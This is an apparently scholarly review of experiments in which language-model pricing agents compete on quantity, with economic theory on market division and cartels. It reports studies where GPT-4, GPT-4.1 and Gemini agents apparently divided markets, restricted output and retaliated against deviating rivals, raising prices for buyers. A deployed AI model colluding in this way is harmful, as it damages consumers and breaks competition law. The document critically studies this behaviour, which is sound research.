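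When costs are equal, the CSR result is stronger evidence than the HHI result, because HHI starts at its minimum and can only rise, while CSR can rise or fall.

### Costs of 49 and 50

Lin and colleagues also tried a much smaller cost difference, giving each firm a cost of 49 for one product and 50 for the other. They report that a pair of GPT-4.1 agents still colluded.

This is the strongest result in either version, because cost differences can explain so little of it. At the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, each firm would make 34.7 units of its cheaper product and 32.7 of the other, giving it 51.5% of one market and 48.5% of the other, nearly an even split. Joint profit is highest when each firm makes 51 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, at a price of 74.5. Each firm's profit would then rise from 1,134 to 1,301 per round. Only about a fifth of this gain would come from lower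 production costs. The rest would come from higher prices, which would reduce buyers' surplus by 43%.

A difference of 1 can still help the firms coordinate, because if each agent favours the product with the lower number next to it, the two will end up in different markets. The test therefore nearly removes the economic reason for specialising but leaves a signal that the agents can use to divide the markets.

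But Lin and colleagues illustrate this result with a single run, and the 2025 prompt could have strengthened the signal by stating that making none of a product may be justified. An agent with costs of 49 and 50 could read this as a suggestion to drop the second product, although the cost difference alone is far too small to make dropping it worthwhile.

### Staying out of the rival's market

Once its rival has left a market, a firm with a unit cost of 40 earns the most by making 60 units. This is true even if the firm cares only about the current round, so restraint isn't needed to explain the low output in the GPT-4.1 run. If a firm did show restraint, it was by staying out of the other market. It could see that the price there was almost 69, and it knew that its unit cost would be 50. By entering with about 19 units, it could have earned roughly 176 more that round, an increase of about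 a tenth.

In the 2024 runs, agents had much less to gain by making more of the rival's main product. When the rival made 80 units of a product, an agent that raised its own output from 5 units to the most profitable level, 10, would add only 12.5 to its profit. An agent could miss that gain by rounding or by ignoring so small an amount, so these runs are weak evidence of whether the agents were deliberately restricting output.

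Lin and colleagues state that agents never re-entered a market they had left. They infer that the agents understood a return would trigger retaliation and leave both firms worse off. In their view, the behaviour resembles subgame-perfect collusion, in which the threat to retaliate is credible.

Notes reproduced in an appendix to the 2025 version give this reading some support. In them, agents record leaving a market and express concern about retaliation. But the appendix also shows an agent planning to re-enter. The agent may not have acted on this plan, so the claim about what agents did may still be true. The plan does make it harder to argue that the agents stayed out because they all understood the consequences of going back.

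Habit could also keep an agent out of a market. It is a simpler explanation than fear of retaliation and would produce the same quantities. The 2024 prompt told agents to lock in an allocation once they were confident in it. An agent that writes in INSIGHTS that B is not worth making will reread this every round and can keep copying it forward without testing it. With a history of 15 rounds, an agent that leaves B in round 10 has no record of its own sales there by round 26, and from then on it sees only zeros next to a price that it could profitably undercut with a few units.

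If no agent ever returned to a market it had left, no rival ever had to respond to a return, so the runs contain no direct evidence of punishment for re-entry. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) counts Lin and colleagues' study among those that rely on outcomes. Tran and Yu's own test instead forces an agent to cheat and measures the rival's response.

### How much the prompt contributed

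The most serious difficulty for Lin and colleagues' conclusion is that the 2025 prompt describes making none of a product as a reasonable option. Leaving a market in this way is the behaviour they want to explain. The advice does not mention the rival or tell the agent to collude, and a business consultant might give the same advice to a company with one unprofitable product. But an agent that follows it will produce the same HHI as one that has reached a tacit understanding with its rival.

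The simplest check would be to delete the sentence and run the game again. Lin and colleagues varied the model, the temperature and the cost gap, but they do not report this comparison. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 runs, in which the agents specialised even though the prompt printed with that version lacks the sentence. But those agents used older models and most ended up overproducing, so the 2024 runs cannot show what the sentence contributed to the GPT-4.1 results.

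The 2025 prompt also warns of losses above 100 units. This is correct for a firm with a cost of 50, because the price falls to 50 when 100 units are on sale. But it is wrong for a firm with a cost of 40, which breaks even at 120 units and would earn 1,000 by selling 100 units on its own. The warning encourages low output, which is one of the signs of collusion that Lin and colleagues look for. Its effect was probably small, since all the benchmarks are well below 100 units, but it might matter more in the opening rounds, when agents are still trying large quantities.

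In response to this kind of concern, Lin and colleagues say that not every deployment has to result in collusion. They worry that "even seemingly benign prompts can give rise to such behavior". They argue that it is enough for regulators that a realistic scenario exists in which agents learn to collude at consumers' expense.

This reply is persuasive as a warning about harm. A company could easily prompt its agent to consider dropping expensive products, and buyers who pay 69 instead of 63 are worse off whatever the agent's reasons. The reply is weaker as a defence of the word "collusion". Rewriting the prompt might solve the problem if the agents left their markets because of a suggestion in the prompt, but if they left because each expected the other to retaliate, the same division could reappear under many different prompts.

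Lin and colleagues acknowledge that two agents and two products are a narrow setting. More firms would find it harder to divide markets, because they would need an allocation that suits all of them, and any one firm could disrupt it.

### An experiment with competitive and neutral wording

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) tested the effect of prompt wording. They had agents running on Google's Gemini choose quantities of two products for two firms. The agents saw past prices, quantities and trends but not the competitor's profit or strategy. One prompt used competitive language, and the other used what Jain and Kiran call neutral or efficient language.

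Firms given the neutral prompt had split the markets completely after two rounds, each dominating one product, while firms given the competitive prompt took five rounds to specialise even partially. Jain and Kiran conclude that talk of efficiency can speed up collusion, and that companies might cause it with harmless-sounding instructions, such as a request to optimise inventory.

The evidence is thin because each prompt was run for only ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran report no repeat runs in their opinion article. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a three-round gap between two runs could be due to chance. In a price-setting experiment summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues ran each of their two prompts 21 times for 300 rounds, and wording affected their results too.

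Jain and Kiran do not report the firms' costs, the demand curve, or any prices or profits. Without the costs, readers cannot calculate how much the firms would specialise at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. They also cannot tell whether buyers were harmed, because that requires knowing prices or total output.

Even if the difference in results between the prompts is real, tone may not have caused it. The competitive prompt tells the agent to maximise profit by outperforming its competitor and to capture market share. A firm that wants market share has a reason to sell in both markets even when this lowers its profit. The neutral prompt is hardly neutral, because it asks for profit through efficient decisions and tells the agent to focus on "balancing supply and demand while maintaining profitability", which sounds like advice not to produce too much. The two prompts therefore gave the agents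 somewhat different goals.

Jain and Kiran list five differences between the prompts: the firm's role, objective, strategy, way of making decisions and view of the market. All five changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Research on price-setting agents has the same problem. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares three prompts and states that two of them differ in their entire framing, and that the third contains a hint about undercutting that the others lack.

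Jain and Kiran suggest that models have read many business texts in which specialisation is the efficient choice, and that the word "efficiency" triggers this pattern. This is the most plausible of their explanations, but they did not test it. They also suggest that neutral language lets the agents communicate more clearly, which is less plausible because the agents had only market data.

Jain and Kiran recommend that companies run "linguistic stress tests" with many simulations and many versions of a prompt before using such agents. The same procedure would improve their experiment, especially if each version changed only one phrase and the costs were equal, so that neither firm had a cost-based reason to leave a market.

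## Cutting output within a shared market

Firms that sell a single product in a single market cannot divide the market by product, so to raise their combined profit they have to sell less in total and let the price rise. HHI and CV do not measure total output, so detecting such a cut requires comparing total output with the Cournot-Nash level.

Low output can be a strategy or a mistake. Deshpande and Jacobson tried to distinguish the two and concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4 was restricting output deliberately.

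### A market in which selling less always pays

In their two-firm market,

price = 300 ÷ Q,

where Q is the firms' total output. This is a constant-elasticity demand curve, meaning that a given percentage change in price always goes with the same percentage change in sales. Here the two changes cancel out, so buyers spend 300 per round whatever the price is.

Each agent chooses its output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. A unit costs 1 to make if the firm invests nothing, about 0.65 if it invests 7.5, and 0.50 if it invests 15, the maximum. The effect lasts for one round, so the firm has to keep investing. With full investment, firm 1 earns

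300 × q₁ ÷ (q₁ + q₂) − 0.5 × q₁ − 15.

One more unit brings in 300 × q₂ ÷ (q₁ + q₂)² and costs 0.5. Setting these equal gives firm 1's best response:

q₁ = √(600 × q₂) − q₂.

At the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, the price is 1, and each firm makes 150 units and earns 60 after investment. The table shows some other outcomes calculated with these formulas.

| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
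|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 (Cournot-Nash) | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |
| 130 and 150 | 1.07 | 59.3 | 70.7 |
| 130 and 130 | 1.15 | 70 | 70 |
| 75 and 75 | 2.00 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 137 and 75 (firm 1 deviates) | 1.41 | 110.4 | 53.6 |

A firm that cuts its output to 130 on its own loses less than 1, but if both firms do so, each gains 10.

The firms' combined revenue in this market is always 300, so every unit they do not make saves its cost, and their combined profit keeps rising as output falls towards zero. There is therefore no joint-profit benchmark, unlike in the two-product game, where firms that cut output too far would earn less than the monopoly profit. Higher profits are weak evidence of skill here, because two agents that both produced too little by mistake would also earn more.

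The consumer surplus ratio is also undefined, because the demand curve rises without limit as output approaches zero and the area under it is infinite. But the change in surplus is finite. When the price doubles from 1 to 2, buyers lose about 208 per round (300 × ln 2), while the two firms together gain 75.

The agents do not have these formulas. Each receives its own output, investment, unit cost and profit for every past round, along with the market price and total output. In a two-firm market, it can calculate its rival's output by subtraction. The prompt describes the product as a commodity with an elastic price and includes instructions to maximize profit and explore widely before settling on a strategy. It also states that the firm last produced about 150 units at a price of 1. The agents therefore have the competitive equilibrium quantity from the start, although the prompt does not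 identify it as such.

### GPT-4 against predictable rivals

Deshpande and Jacobson first checked whether a language model could find the most profitable decisions when its rival was a simple program. Against a program that always played the Cournot-Nash output, GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium output and investment in all three runs, after 30 rounds on average. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

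Against the other program, a best-response agent, GPT-4 again reached the equilibrium in all three runs of 300 rounds, with average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 over the last 100 rounds. GPT-4o's averages were 0.85, 1.01 and 0.97.

These tests show that GPT-4 could find the best output from market feedback. The quantity in the prompt may have helped, but in the run that Deshpande and Jacobson illustrate, the agent tried various strategies before returning to that quantity. The tests were also easier than playing another language model, because the best output to settle on is 150 units against either program, and an agent gains nothing by producing less. If it halves its output to 75, a best-response agent makes 137 units the next round and takes most of the market.

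### GPT-4 against itself

With GPT-4 running both firms, output no longer settled at the equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson ran this market nine times for 300 rounds and averaged the last 50. Some firms' output fell to about half the Cournot-Nash level. Average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Cournot-Nash price, and some went above 200%. Because price times output is constant in this market, a price at 180% of the Cournot-Nash level means total output was about 56% of its equilibrium level.

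The abstract overstates this result. It reports prices up to "200% above" the Nash level, or triple that level, but the body of the paper reports prices up to 200% of it, or double. The figure in the body fits the output data, since the price doubles when both firms halve their output. Tripling it would require total output to fall by two-thirds.

Profits were mostly higher than at the equilibrium, but the two firms did not always share the gains evenly. Investment stayed much closer to the equilibrium than output did, and never fell below about 80% of its Cournot-Nash level. In a run that Deshpande and Jacobson show in full, the price rose gradually and then stayed within a range. This might have happened because the agents were learning to trust each other, or because of the confusion that was possible in the two-product game, where each agent could attribute profits to its own cuts when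 its rival's cuts had produced them.

### Five firms, one of which gains from the others' restraint

Deshpande and Jacobson had five GPT-4 agents run firms with equilibrium market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The larger firms had lower costs. In three runs of 300 rounds, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, which means total output was 11% to 24% below it.

The four larger firms all produced less than their equilibrium quantities. The smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. It was free-riding, benefiting from the high price without helping to sustain it.

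The price in this market is 1,000 ÷ Q. If the four larger firms each cut their output by a fifth and the smallest raises its own from 50 to 70 units, the price rises by 20%, which is within the range that Deshpande and Jacobson observed.

| Equilibrium share | Unit cost | Output: equilibrium, then example | Profit: equilibrium, then example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.65 | 350, 280 | 98, 131 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 250, 200 | 50, 78 |
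| 20% | 0.80 | 200, 160 | 32, 57 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 150, 120 | 18, 38 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 50, 70 | 2, 17 |

All five firms gain, but the smallest gains by far the most relative to its size. Most of its gain comes from the other firms' cuts. At the equilibrium, it earns a margin of only 0.05 per unit, so even a modest price rise multiplies its profit. If it had stayed at 50 units while the others cut back, its profit would have risen from 2 to nearly 14.

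Its extra 20 units then lower the price by about 0.03. It loses 1.5 on the 50 units it was already selling but earns 5.1 on the new ones, so its profit rises by about a quarter. If the largest firm added the same 20 units instead, it would earn 11.1 on them but lose 8.3 on its other 280, and its profit would rise by only 2%. Expanding is therefore much more tempting for a firm with few existing sales.

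Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that the smallest firm's agent judged its expansion too minor to break up the larger firms' arrangement. A simpler explanation is that the agent was maximising its own firm's profit. If the other four firms make 760 units in total, as in the example, its best response is about 134 units. Deshpande and Jacobson are more convincing when they argue that GPT-4 does not simply favour low output, since the same model with the same instructions produced more than the equilibrium quantity when it ran a small firm.

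The price increases were smaller than the largest ones in the two-firm market, and smaller still in a six-firm version, at about 8% to 20%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found a steeper decline among price-setting agents, whose prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The figures are not directly comparable, because the demand curves differ and Deshpande and Jacobson's larger markets contain firms of unequal size. But in both studies, restraint appears to weaken as the number of firms grows.

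### Whether the restraint was deliberate

Deshpande and Jacobson give two main reasons for calling the restraint a deliberate choice. First, the agents invested almost optimally while producing far too little, so they seem to have been able to optimise. Second, the agents could always have reached the equilibrium quickly. The researchers calculated what would happen if both agents switched to best responses from each combination of outputs observed in the two-firm runs. Output would have come within 1% of the equilibrium after three rounds on average, and after at most six in the five-firm market.

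The investment decision is much easier than the output decision, because the best output depends on what a rival is about to do. The prompt gives the maximum investment and the resulting unit cost, and investing the maximum is the most profitable choice for any firm that makes at least 40% of its equilibrium output. An agent that always invested the maximum would get this decision right without understanding the market.

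The speed of convergence depends on the demand curve, so it is not evidence about the agents. If both firms mistakenly made only 20 units, best responses would take them to 90 units, then 142, then just under 150. The calculation would give the same result for agents that had chosen their quantities at random. It shows that the equilibrium was reachable but doesn't explain why the agents stayed away from it.

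GPT-4's success against the two programs is better evidence because it rules out a general inability to find the best output, but GPT-4 could still be confused in a market where the rival is experimenting too.

Research on electricity markets offers stricter tests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulate power generators run by reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn by trial and error. They argue that high profits alone do not establish tacit collusion, and look for three further signs:

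- A generator could earn more in the short run by deviating, but would end up earning less once the others responded in their own interest.
- The high profits shrink when the agents have little memory and care mainly about immediate profit.
- The other generators respond to a deviation by bidding more aggressively, and later return to their earlier bids.

The two-firm GPT-4 market passes the profitability test. When both firms make 75 units, one of them can raise its profit from 97.5 to 110.4 by expanding to 137, but if both then keep playing best responses, each ends up earning 60. But every equal cut below 150 units passes this test, even an accidental one. Deshpande and Jacobson did not test shortsighted agents or force an agent to deviate, and they leave open whether a threat of retaliation or "a measure of implicit trust" sustained the high prices. They also ran markets in which best-response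 programs controlled the largest firms, and prices there moved towards the equilibrium.

Deshpande and Jacobson's results therefore show that GPT-4 agents restrict output when they play each other, but not that they do so on purpose. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Deshpande and Jacobson finished their experiments in March 2025, so newer models could behave differently.

### Gemini agents and the fairness explanation

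Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute its restraint largely to reasoning about fairness. In their two-player Cournot game, each agent's profit is

q₁ × (15 − q₁ − q₂),

and likewise for the other agent. Each makes 5 units at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium and earns 25. Their combined profit is highest at 3.75 units each, when each earns 28.1.

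Both agents started at 5 units. In round 2, agent 1 cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1 earned 24 and agent 2 earned 30. Agent 1 then cut to 3.75 and agent 2 cut to 4. By round 5, without exchanging messages, both were producing 3.75, the joint-profit benchmark.

Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but they count only the agents' own payoffs. If the agents are firms selling to the public, buyers lose 44% of their surplus, the same share they lose in the equal-cost version of the two-product game when firms restrict output to the monopoly level.

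To explain the agents' choices, Yao and colleagues suppose that each one maximises more than its own profit. For two agents, their formula is

V₁ = π₁ + θ × π₂ − (γ ÷ 2) × (q₁ − q₂)²,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two profits. The weight θ measures how much agent 1 cares about agent 2's profit, and γ measures how much it dislikes unequal output. Agents do not know their rival's profit, so they estimate it by assuming that the rival is like themselves. If γ is 0, agent 1's choice reveals its θ:

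θ = (15 − 2q₁ − q₂) ÷ q₂.

When both agents produce 5 units, θ is 0, which means agent 1 gives no weight to its rival's profit. If agent 1 cuts its output to 4 units while its rival produces 5, θ is 0.4. When both produce 3.75 units, θ is 1, which means agent 1 gives its rival's profit the same weight as its own.

The formula converts quantities into weights, but it cannot show that the agent has those preferences. A single quantity cannot determine both θ and γ. The drop to 4 units fits θ = 0.4 and γ = 0, but it fits θ = 0.6 and γ = 1 equally well. An agent that cared only about its own long-run profit might also cut its output to invite its rival to do the same.

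Yao and colleagues then made the other agent deviate by setting its output to 5.625 units, the most profitable response to 3.75. Agent 1 raised its own output to 5, which left the deviating agent earning 24.6, less than the 28.1 it earned by cooperating. When the deviating agent's output then fell to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness, and read it as a sign that agent 1 dislikes unequal outcomes. But a purely self-interested agent would have raised its output to 4.7 units anyway, so only the remaining 0.3 units need another explanation. Five units is also the equilibrium quantity, which an agent might return to once cooperation had failed.

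The agents' restraint weakened at the end of the game, so "fairness" may be the wrong word for it. Agent 1 raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent played its exact best response, 5.25 units. The theory of repeated games predicts this change if agents hold back only to preserve future cooperation, whereas an agent that valued equal outcomes for their own sake would have no reason to stop holding back in the last round. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents discard their social preferences when there is no future cooperation left to protect.

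They also propose rules for how the weights change over time. Under one rule, θ shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left and falls sharply after a deviation. They derived these rules from the agents' written reasoning and fitted them to the same experiments, so a good fit would not be an independent test. The fit is also not especially good. In a ten-round game, θ can be at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9 under the rule, but the values calculated from the agents' choices were 1.0 and 0.6.

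A more serious problem is that the prompt used to study cooperation may have told the agents to cooperate. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, play converged to the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. When they asked for total profit over several rounds without further advice, the agents changed their output slowly and the result depended on where they started. The researchers wrote a different prompt to study cooperation, and the example they print comes from another game, in which agents bid for network capacity. It explains that everyone gains if all bids fall together, makes low bids the goal, and tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it.

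An agent following these instructions would signal, reciprocate and retaliate much as the Gemini agents did. Yao and colleagues do not print a cooperative prompt for the Cournot game, so it is unclear how much those agents were told about how to cooperate. If they were given similar instructions, the experiment shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy, which is less surprising than inventing one.

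In the reasoning printed from the network game, the agent argues for continuing mostly because cooperation is profitable. It notes that its profit has risen from 0.50 to 0.566 and calculates that both would earn 0.90 if its opponent matched its bid. It also mentions equalising profits, but fairness is not its focus here either.

Two other results are relevant to the fairness explanation. Two agents still behaved alike when one had a small advantage, but they switched abruptly to best responses when the advantage was large. And in games with more than two agents, cooperation broke down when each agent could see only the others' combined output. An agent needs only that total to calculate its own profit, so Yao and colleagues infer that cooperation depended on agents comparing themselves with individual rivals. The agents may instead have been unable to tell who was cooperating. Either way,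 the result conflicts with the result from the five-firm GPT-4 market, where agents saw only total output and prices still stayed above the equilibrium.

### Restraint in a single round, and agents that show none

Some models restrict output even when doing so cannot secure future cooperation. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play a one-round Cournot game. They ran each pairing 300 times, and the agents had no memory of earlier games. Models from the Llama and Qwen families competed aggressively, but most of the Granite and Mistral models chose lower, more cooperative quantities.

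Those low quantities cannot be tacit collusion in the strict sense, because rivals had no later round in which to reward or punish each other. They must reflect either a general tendency of the model or a failure to work out the best output. Restraint often reduced profit. On a profit scale from 0 to 100, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model averaged 7.8, while the largest Llama model averaged 48.9. But high output did not guarantee a high score. The smaller Qwen model scored 23.2, slightly less than the smallest Granite model.

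This makes low output in a repeated game harder to interpret, since some models produce little even when they have no strategic reason to. A one-round control with the same model would help separate a general tendency to produce little from a response to the rival. Mammadli and colleagues also needed about 150 repetitions before comparisons between models stabilised. Their games lasted only one round, so the number does not apply directly to 300-round runs, but it is a reason for caution about differences between GPT models that played three runs each.

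Other agents have shown no lasting restraint, even in repeated play. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had language-model suppliers choose quantities for ten rounds without seeing each other's decisions. Two suppliers with no production costs moved towards the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. Three suppliers with unit costs of 15, 20 and 25 varied their quantities more, but stayed around their equilibrium levels.

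Ten rounds may have been too few for the agents to begin restricting output, although the Gemini agents needed only five. Wang and colleagues also connected their model to a library of textbooks, training materials and encyclopaedia entries, which may have made the standard solution easier to find. An agent that recognises a Cournot game may calculate the equilibrium. Their result shows that language models do not always restrict output when they compete on quantity.

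### Electricity: high prices without withheld supply

Electricity generation is one of the industries where output restriction matters most. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes two forms: physical withholding, where a producer does not offer some of its generating capacity, and economic withholding, where it offers that capacity at such a high price that nobody buys it. A large producer can profit from either without help from its rivals, so withholding is not proof of collusion.

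The volume sold matters as well as the price. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) used GPT-5 mini to trade for ten households selling spare solar power and ten buying it. Over 100 daily auctions, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, past the equilibrium of 15, but the amount traded stayed high throughout.

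The sellers therefore did not raise the price by holding back supply. They could not do so directly, because the simulation put all their spare power on the market and let them choose only their asking prices. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the increase to the buyers' alternative, which was to pay the utility 20 cents. Buyers still gained by accepting any lower price, so sellers kept asking for slightly more. A simple learning algorithm also settled above the equilibrium, at about 16.5 cents, so only part of the increase is specific to language models.

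Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulated generators also compete on price, and total demand in their market is fixed. One generator can sell less by asking too high a price, but the generators together cannot reduce total electricity consumption. Testing for physical withholding would require agents that decide how much capacity to offer, in a market where buyers use less when the price rises.

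## How dividing markets differs from fixing prices

Before firms that share a market can collude, they have to agree on the price and on how much each of them may sell. This can take a lot of work, as it did in the citric acid cartel. *Is the Tariff the 'Mother of Trusts'?* (Bond and Syropoulos, 2005) reports that senior executives set up the cartel, and lower-level staff then worked out prices and exact market shares. The companies exchanged information to check that everyone complied, and a company that had sold too much had to buy the excess from one that had sold too little.

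Dividing markets requires only an understanding about who sells where. A firm that is alone in a market earns the most by producing the monopoly quantity, so the firms never have to discuss prices. A firm that produces too much in its own market mainly reduces its own profit, whereas in a shared market every extra unit also lowers the price that its rival receives.

Division is therefore simpler to run, but firms also have more reason to break it when they choose quantities and have equal costs.

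### How tempting it is to cheat

Suppose every unit in the two-product game costs 50, and any deviation sends both firms back to their Cournot-Nash output permanently. Under either form of collusion, each firm earns 1,250 per round while the collusion lasts and 1,111 after it collapses. Cheating therefore costs a firm 138.9 in every later round under both forms, and only the immediate gain from cheating differs between them.

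If the firms share both markets, each makes 25 units of each product and earns 625 in each market. If one firm keeps making 25 units, the other earns the most by making 37.5. The price then falls from 75 to 68.75, and the firm that raised its output earns 703.1, a gain of 78.1 per market and 156.25 in total.

If the firms divide the markets, each makes 50 units of one product. A firm that enters its rival's market does best by selling 25 units there. The price in that market falls to 62.5, and the firm earns 12.5 × 25 = 312.5 on top of the profit from its own market. This is twice what it would gain by breaking a price-fixing agreement.

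For a firm with discount factor δ, losing L in every later round is worth L × δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if this is at least as large as the immediate gain G, which means that

δ ≥ G ÷ (G + L).

Sharing therefore requires a discount factor of at least 9/17, or 0.53, and dividing requires at least 9/13, or 0.69. Dividing requires more because a firm that overproduces in a shared market lowers the price of the 25 units it was already selling there, whereas an entrant has no existing sales in the market it enters. Bond and Syropoulos found in *Trade costs and multimarket collusion* (2008) that, for this reason, the most profitable stable cartel may have firms selling in each other's territory even when transport is costly.

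When firms set prices for identical products, they have the same incentive to break a market-division agreement as a price-fixing agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the collusive price of 75 gains an extra 1,250 in profit. Under price fixing, it takes its rival's half of both markets, and under market division, it takes all of its rival's market. Both agreements therefore have the usual two-firm discount factor threshold of 0.5.

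The comparison changes when costs are unequal, as in the table, where each firm makes one product at the lower cost and the other at 50. When firms share markets, they sell the total quantity that maximizes joint profit and keep the market shares they would have at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. The last column assumes that a firm can serve every customer it attracts.

*This reference's own calculations: the lowest discount factor at which cheating does not pay.*

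| Cost per unit | Sharing, firms choose quantities | Dividing, firms choose quantities | Dividing, firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 49 and 50 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 45 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 40 and 50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With costs of 40 and 50, entering the rival's market brings in only 200, and the collapse that follows costs 356 per round, so division is easier to sustain than sharing. The ranking reverses at a cost difference of a little over 6. Bond and Syropoulos show that the threshold for division falls towards zero as selling in the rival's market becomes prohibitively expensive, which happens at a cost of 70 in this game.

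When firms choose prices, a cost difference has the opposite effect. Competing firms with costs of 40 and 50 already serve one market each and earn 1,000, so a return to competition is a milder punishment for them than for firms with equal costs.

These thresholds show whether cheating would be profitable, not which arrangement firms will choose. The GPT-4o agents with equal costs shared both markets, which fits the thresholds. But the GPT-4.1 agents with costs of 49 and 50 colluded by dividing the markets, according to Lin and colleagues, even though sharing would have been easier to sustain. If those agents were colluding, they must have divided the markets for some reason other than a weaker temptation to cheat.

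### Fixed costs and visible entry

One possible reason to divide markets is the fixed cost of serving each one. Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, study two quantity-setting firms that pay such a cost. They find that production quotas in shared markets are easier to sustain than market division when the cost is low, and harder when it is high. In the equal-cost version of the two-product game, quotas and division would be equally easy to sustain at a fixed cost of about 74 per market and round, by this reference's calculation. The game has no such cost, so this cannot explain what the agents did, though real firms with depots, licences or sales teams often face one.

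Whether a firm can see a rival's entry before choosing its own quantities also matters. The agents in the two-product game cannot, because they choose both quantities at once. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, instead assume that firms first decide which markets to enter, see each other's decisions, and only then choose quantities or prices.

When firms choose quantities, early warning of entry makes a division harder to sustain. The incumbent responds to the entrant by cutting its output from 50 units to 33.3, which raises the entrant's profit from 312.5 to 555.6. The level of patience needed to sustain the division therefore rises from 0.69 to 0.8. When firms set prices for identical products, the incumbent responds by cutting its price to cost, so the entrant gains nothing and even very impatient firms can sustain a division. Byford and Gans conclude that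 division has the advantage where competition within a market would be fierce.

### Firms that meet in several markets

Market division requires at least two markets, so it belongs to the theory of multimarket contact. Economists usually trace this theory to *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which identified the conditions under which firms can cooperate more because they meet in more than one market.

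As Byford and Gans explain, Bernheim and Whinston showed that contact across identical markets makes a cartel no more stable than contact in one, because a firm that can be punished in both markets can also cheat in both. In the equal-cost game, a firm sharing one market would gain 78.1 by cheating and then lose 69.4 per round. Adding the second market doubles both figures, so the threshold stays at 9/17.

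Meeting in more than one market helps firms divide markets when each firm has lower costs in a different one. With costs of 40 and 50, the weaker firm in a market earns 356 there at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. If this were the only market, the firm would have no reason to leave without being paid. With a second market where it is the stronger firm, it gives up 356 in the first and gains 711 in the second once its rival leaves. *Credible collusion in multimarket oligopoly* (Sorenson, 2007) describes how such reciprocal advantages allow firms to develop "spheres of influence".

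Each firm also has to receive enough markets to keep it from cheating. In Byford and Gans's model with identical markets, the firm with the fewest markets is the most tempted to cheat, because it has the fewest markets of its own to lose and can invade the most markets held by others. A cartel can reduce this problem by giving every member the same number of markets and letting all firms compete in any left over.

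Evidence from real cartels is mixed. Roux, Santos-Pinto and Thöni (2016), in *Home Bias in Multimarket Cournot Games*, list several whose members reserved home markets for local producers, including those for the animal-feed additive lysine and for electrical switchgear. But *The effect of competition on trade*, a study of seven international cartels, found no significant change in the geography of trade after the cartels broke up. If they had kept their members out of one another's territories, trade between those territories should have grown.

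### Noticing a deviation and settling on a pattern

A market division is easy to monitor because a firm that has a market to itself needs to know only whether anyone else has started selling there. In a shared market, a fall in price might mean that the rival has cheated or that demand has weakened. Norman, an economist at Tufts University, argues that firms can sustain an agreement to stay out of each other's markets because violations are easy to observe.

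The effect of better monitoring can be calculated. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* contains a model of price-setting firms in which a rival notices a deviation only with probability ρ. The condition for collusion becomes

δ ≥ G ÷ (G + ρL),

where G and L are again the gain and the later loss per round. Applied to the equal-cost quantity game, this gives a simple result. If firms always notice entry but notice overproduction in a shared market only half the time, sharing and dividing both require a discount factor of 0.69. If they miss overproduction more often than that, division is easier to sustain.

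In Lin and colleagues' experiments, demand never changed and each agent saw its own market share, so it could in principle have detected either kind of cheating. Division helped more by making the rival's behavior easier to interpret. When two agents are still experimenting, an increase in the rival's output from 25 units to 30 could be cheating or another trial, whereas an increase from 0 to 5 looks more like a decision to enter the market.

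An Australian case shows how quickly a firm can notice entry. Byford and Gans describe two newspaper publishers, Rural Press and Waikerie, which operated in different towns along the Murray River. When Waikerie began selling papers and advertising in one of Rural Press's towns, somebody sent Rural Press copies of the pages. Rural Press wrote that it might have to expand into new areas itself, and Waikerie promptly withdrew. The courts treated this as an anticompetitive agreement and fined both companies.

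Authorities can also see when firms divide a market. Byford and Gans note that in 1964 the economist George Stigler dismissed dividing up customers as a way to collude because it so obviously violated the Sherman Act. They think a division is now hard to prosecute without evidence of an agreement, such as the Rural Press letter. Firms that divide markets successfully may never need to send such a letter. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court did not accept that regional telephone companies must have been conspiring because they stayed out of each other's territories.

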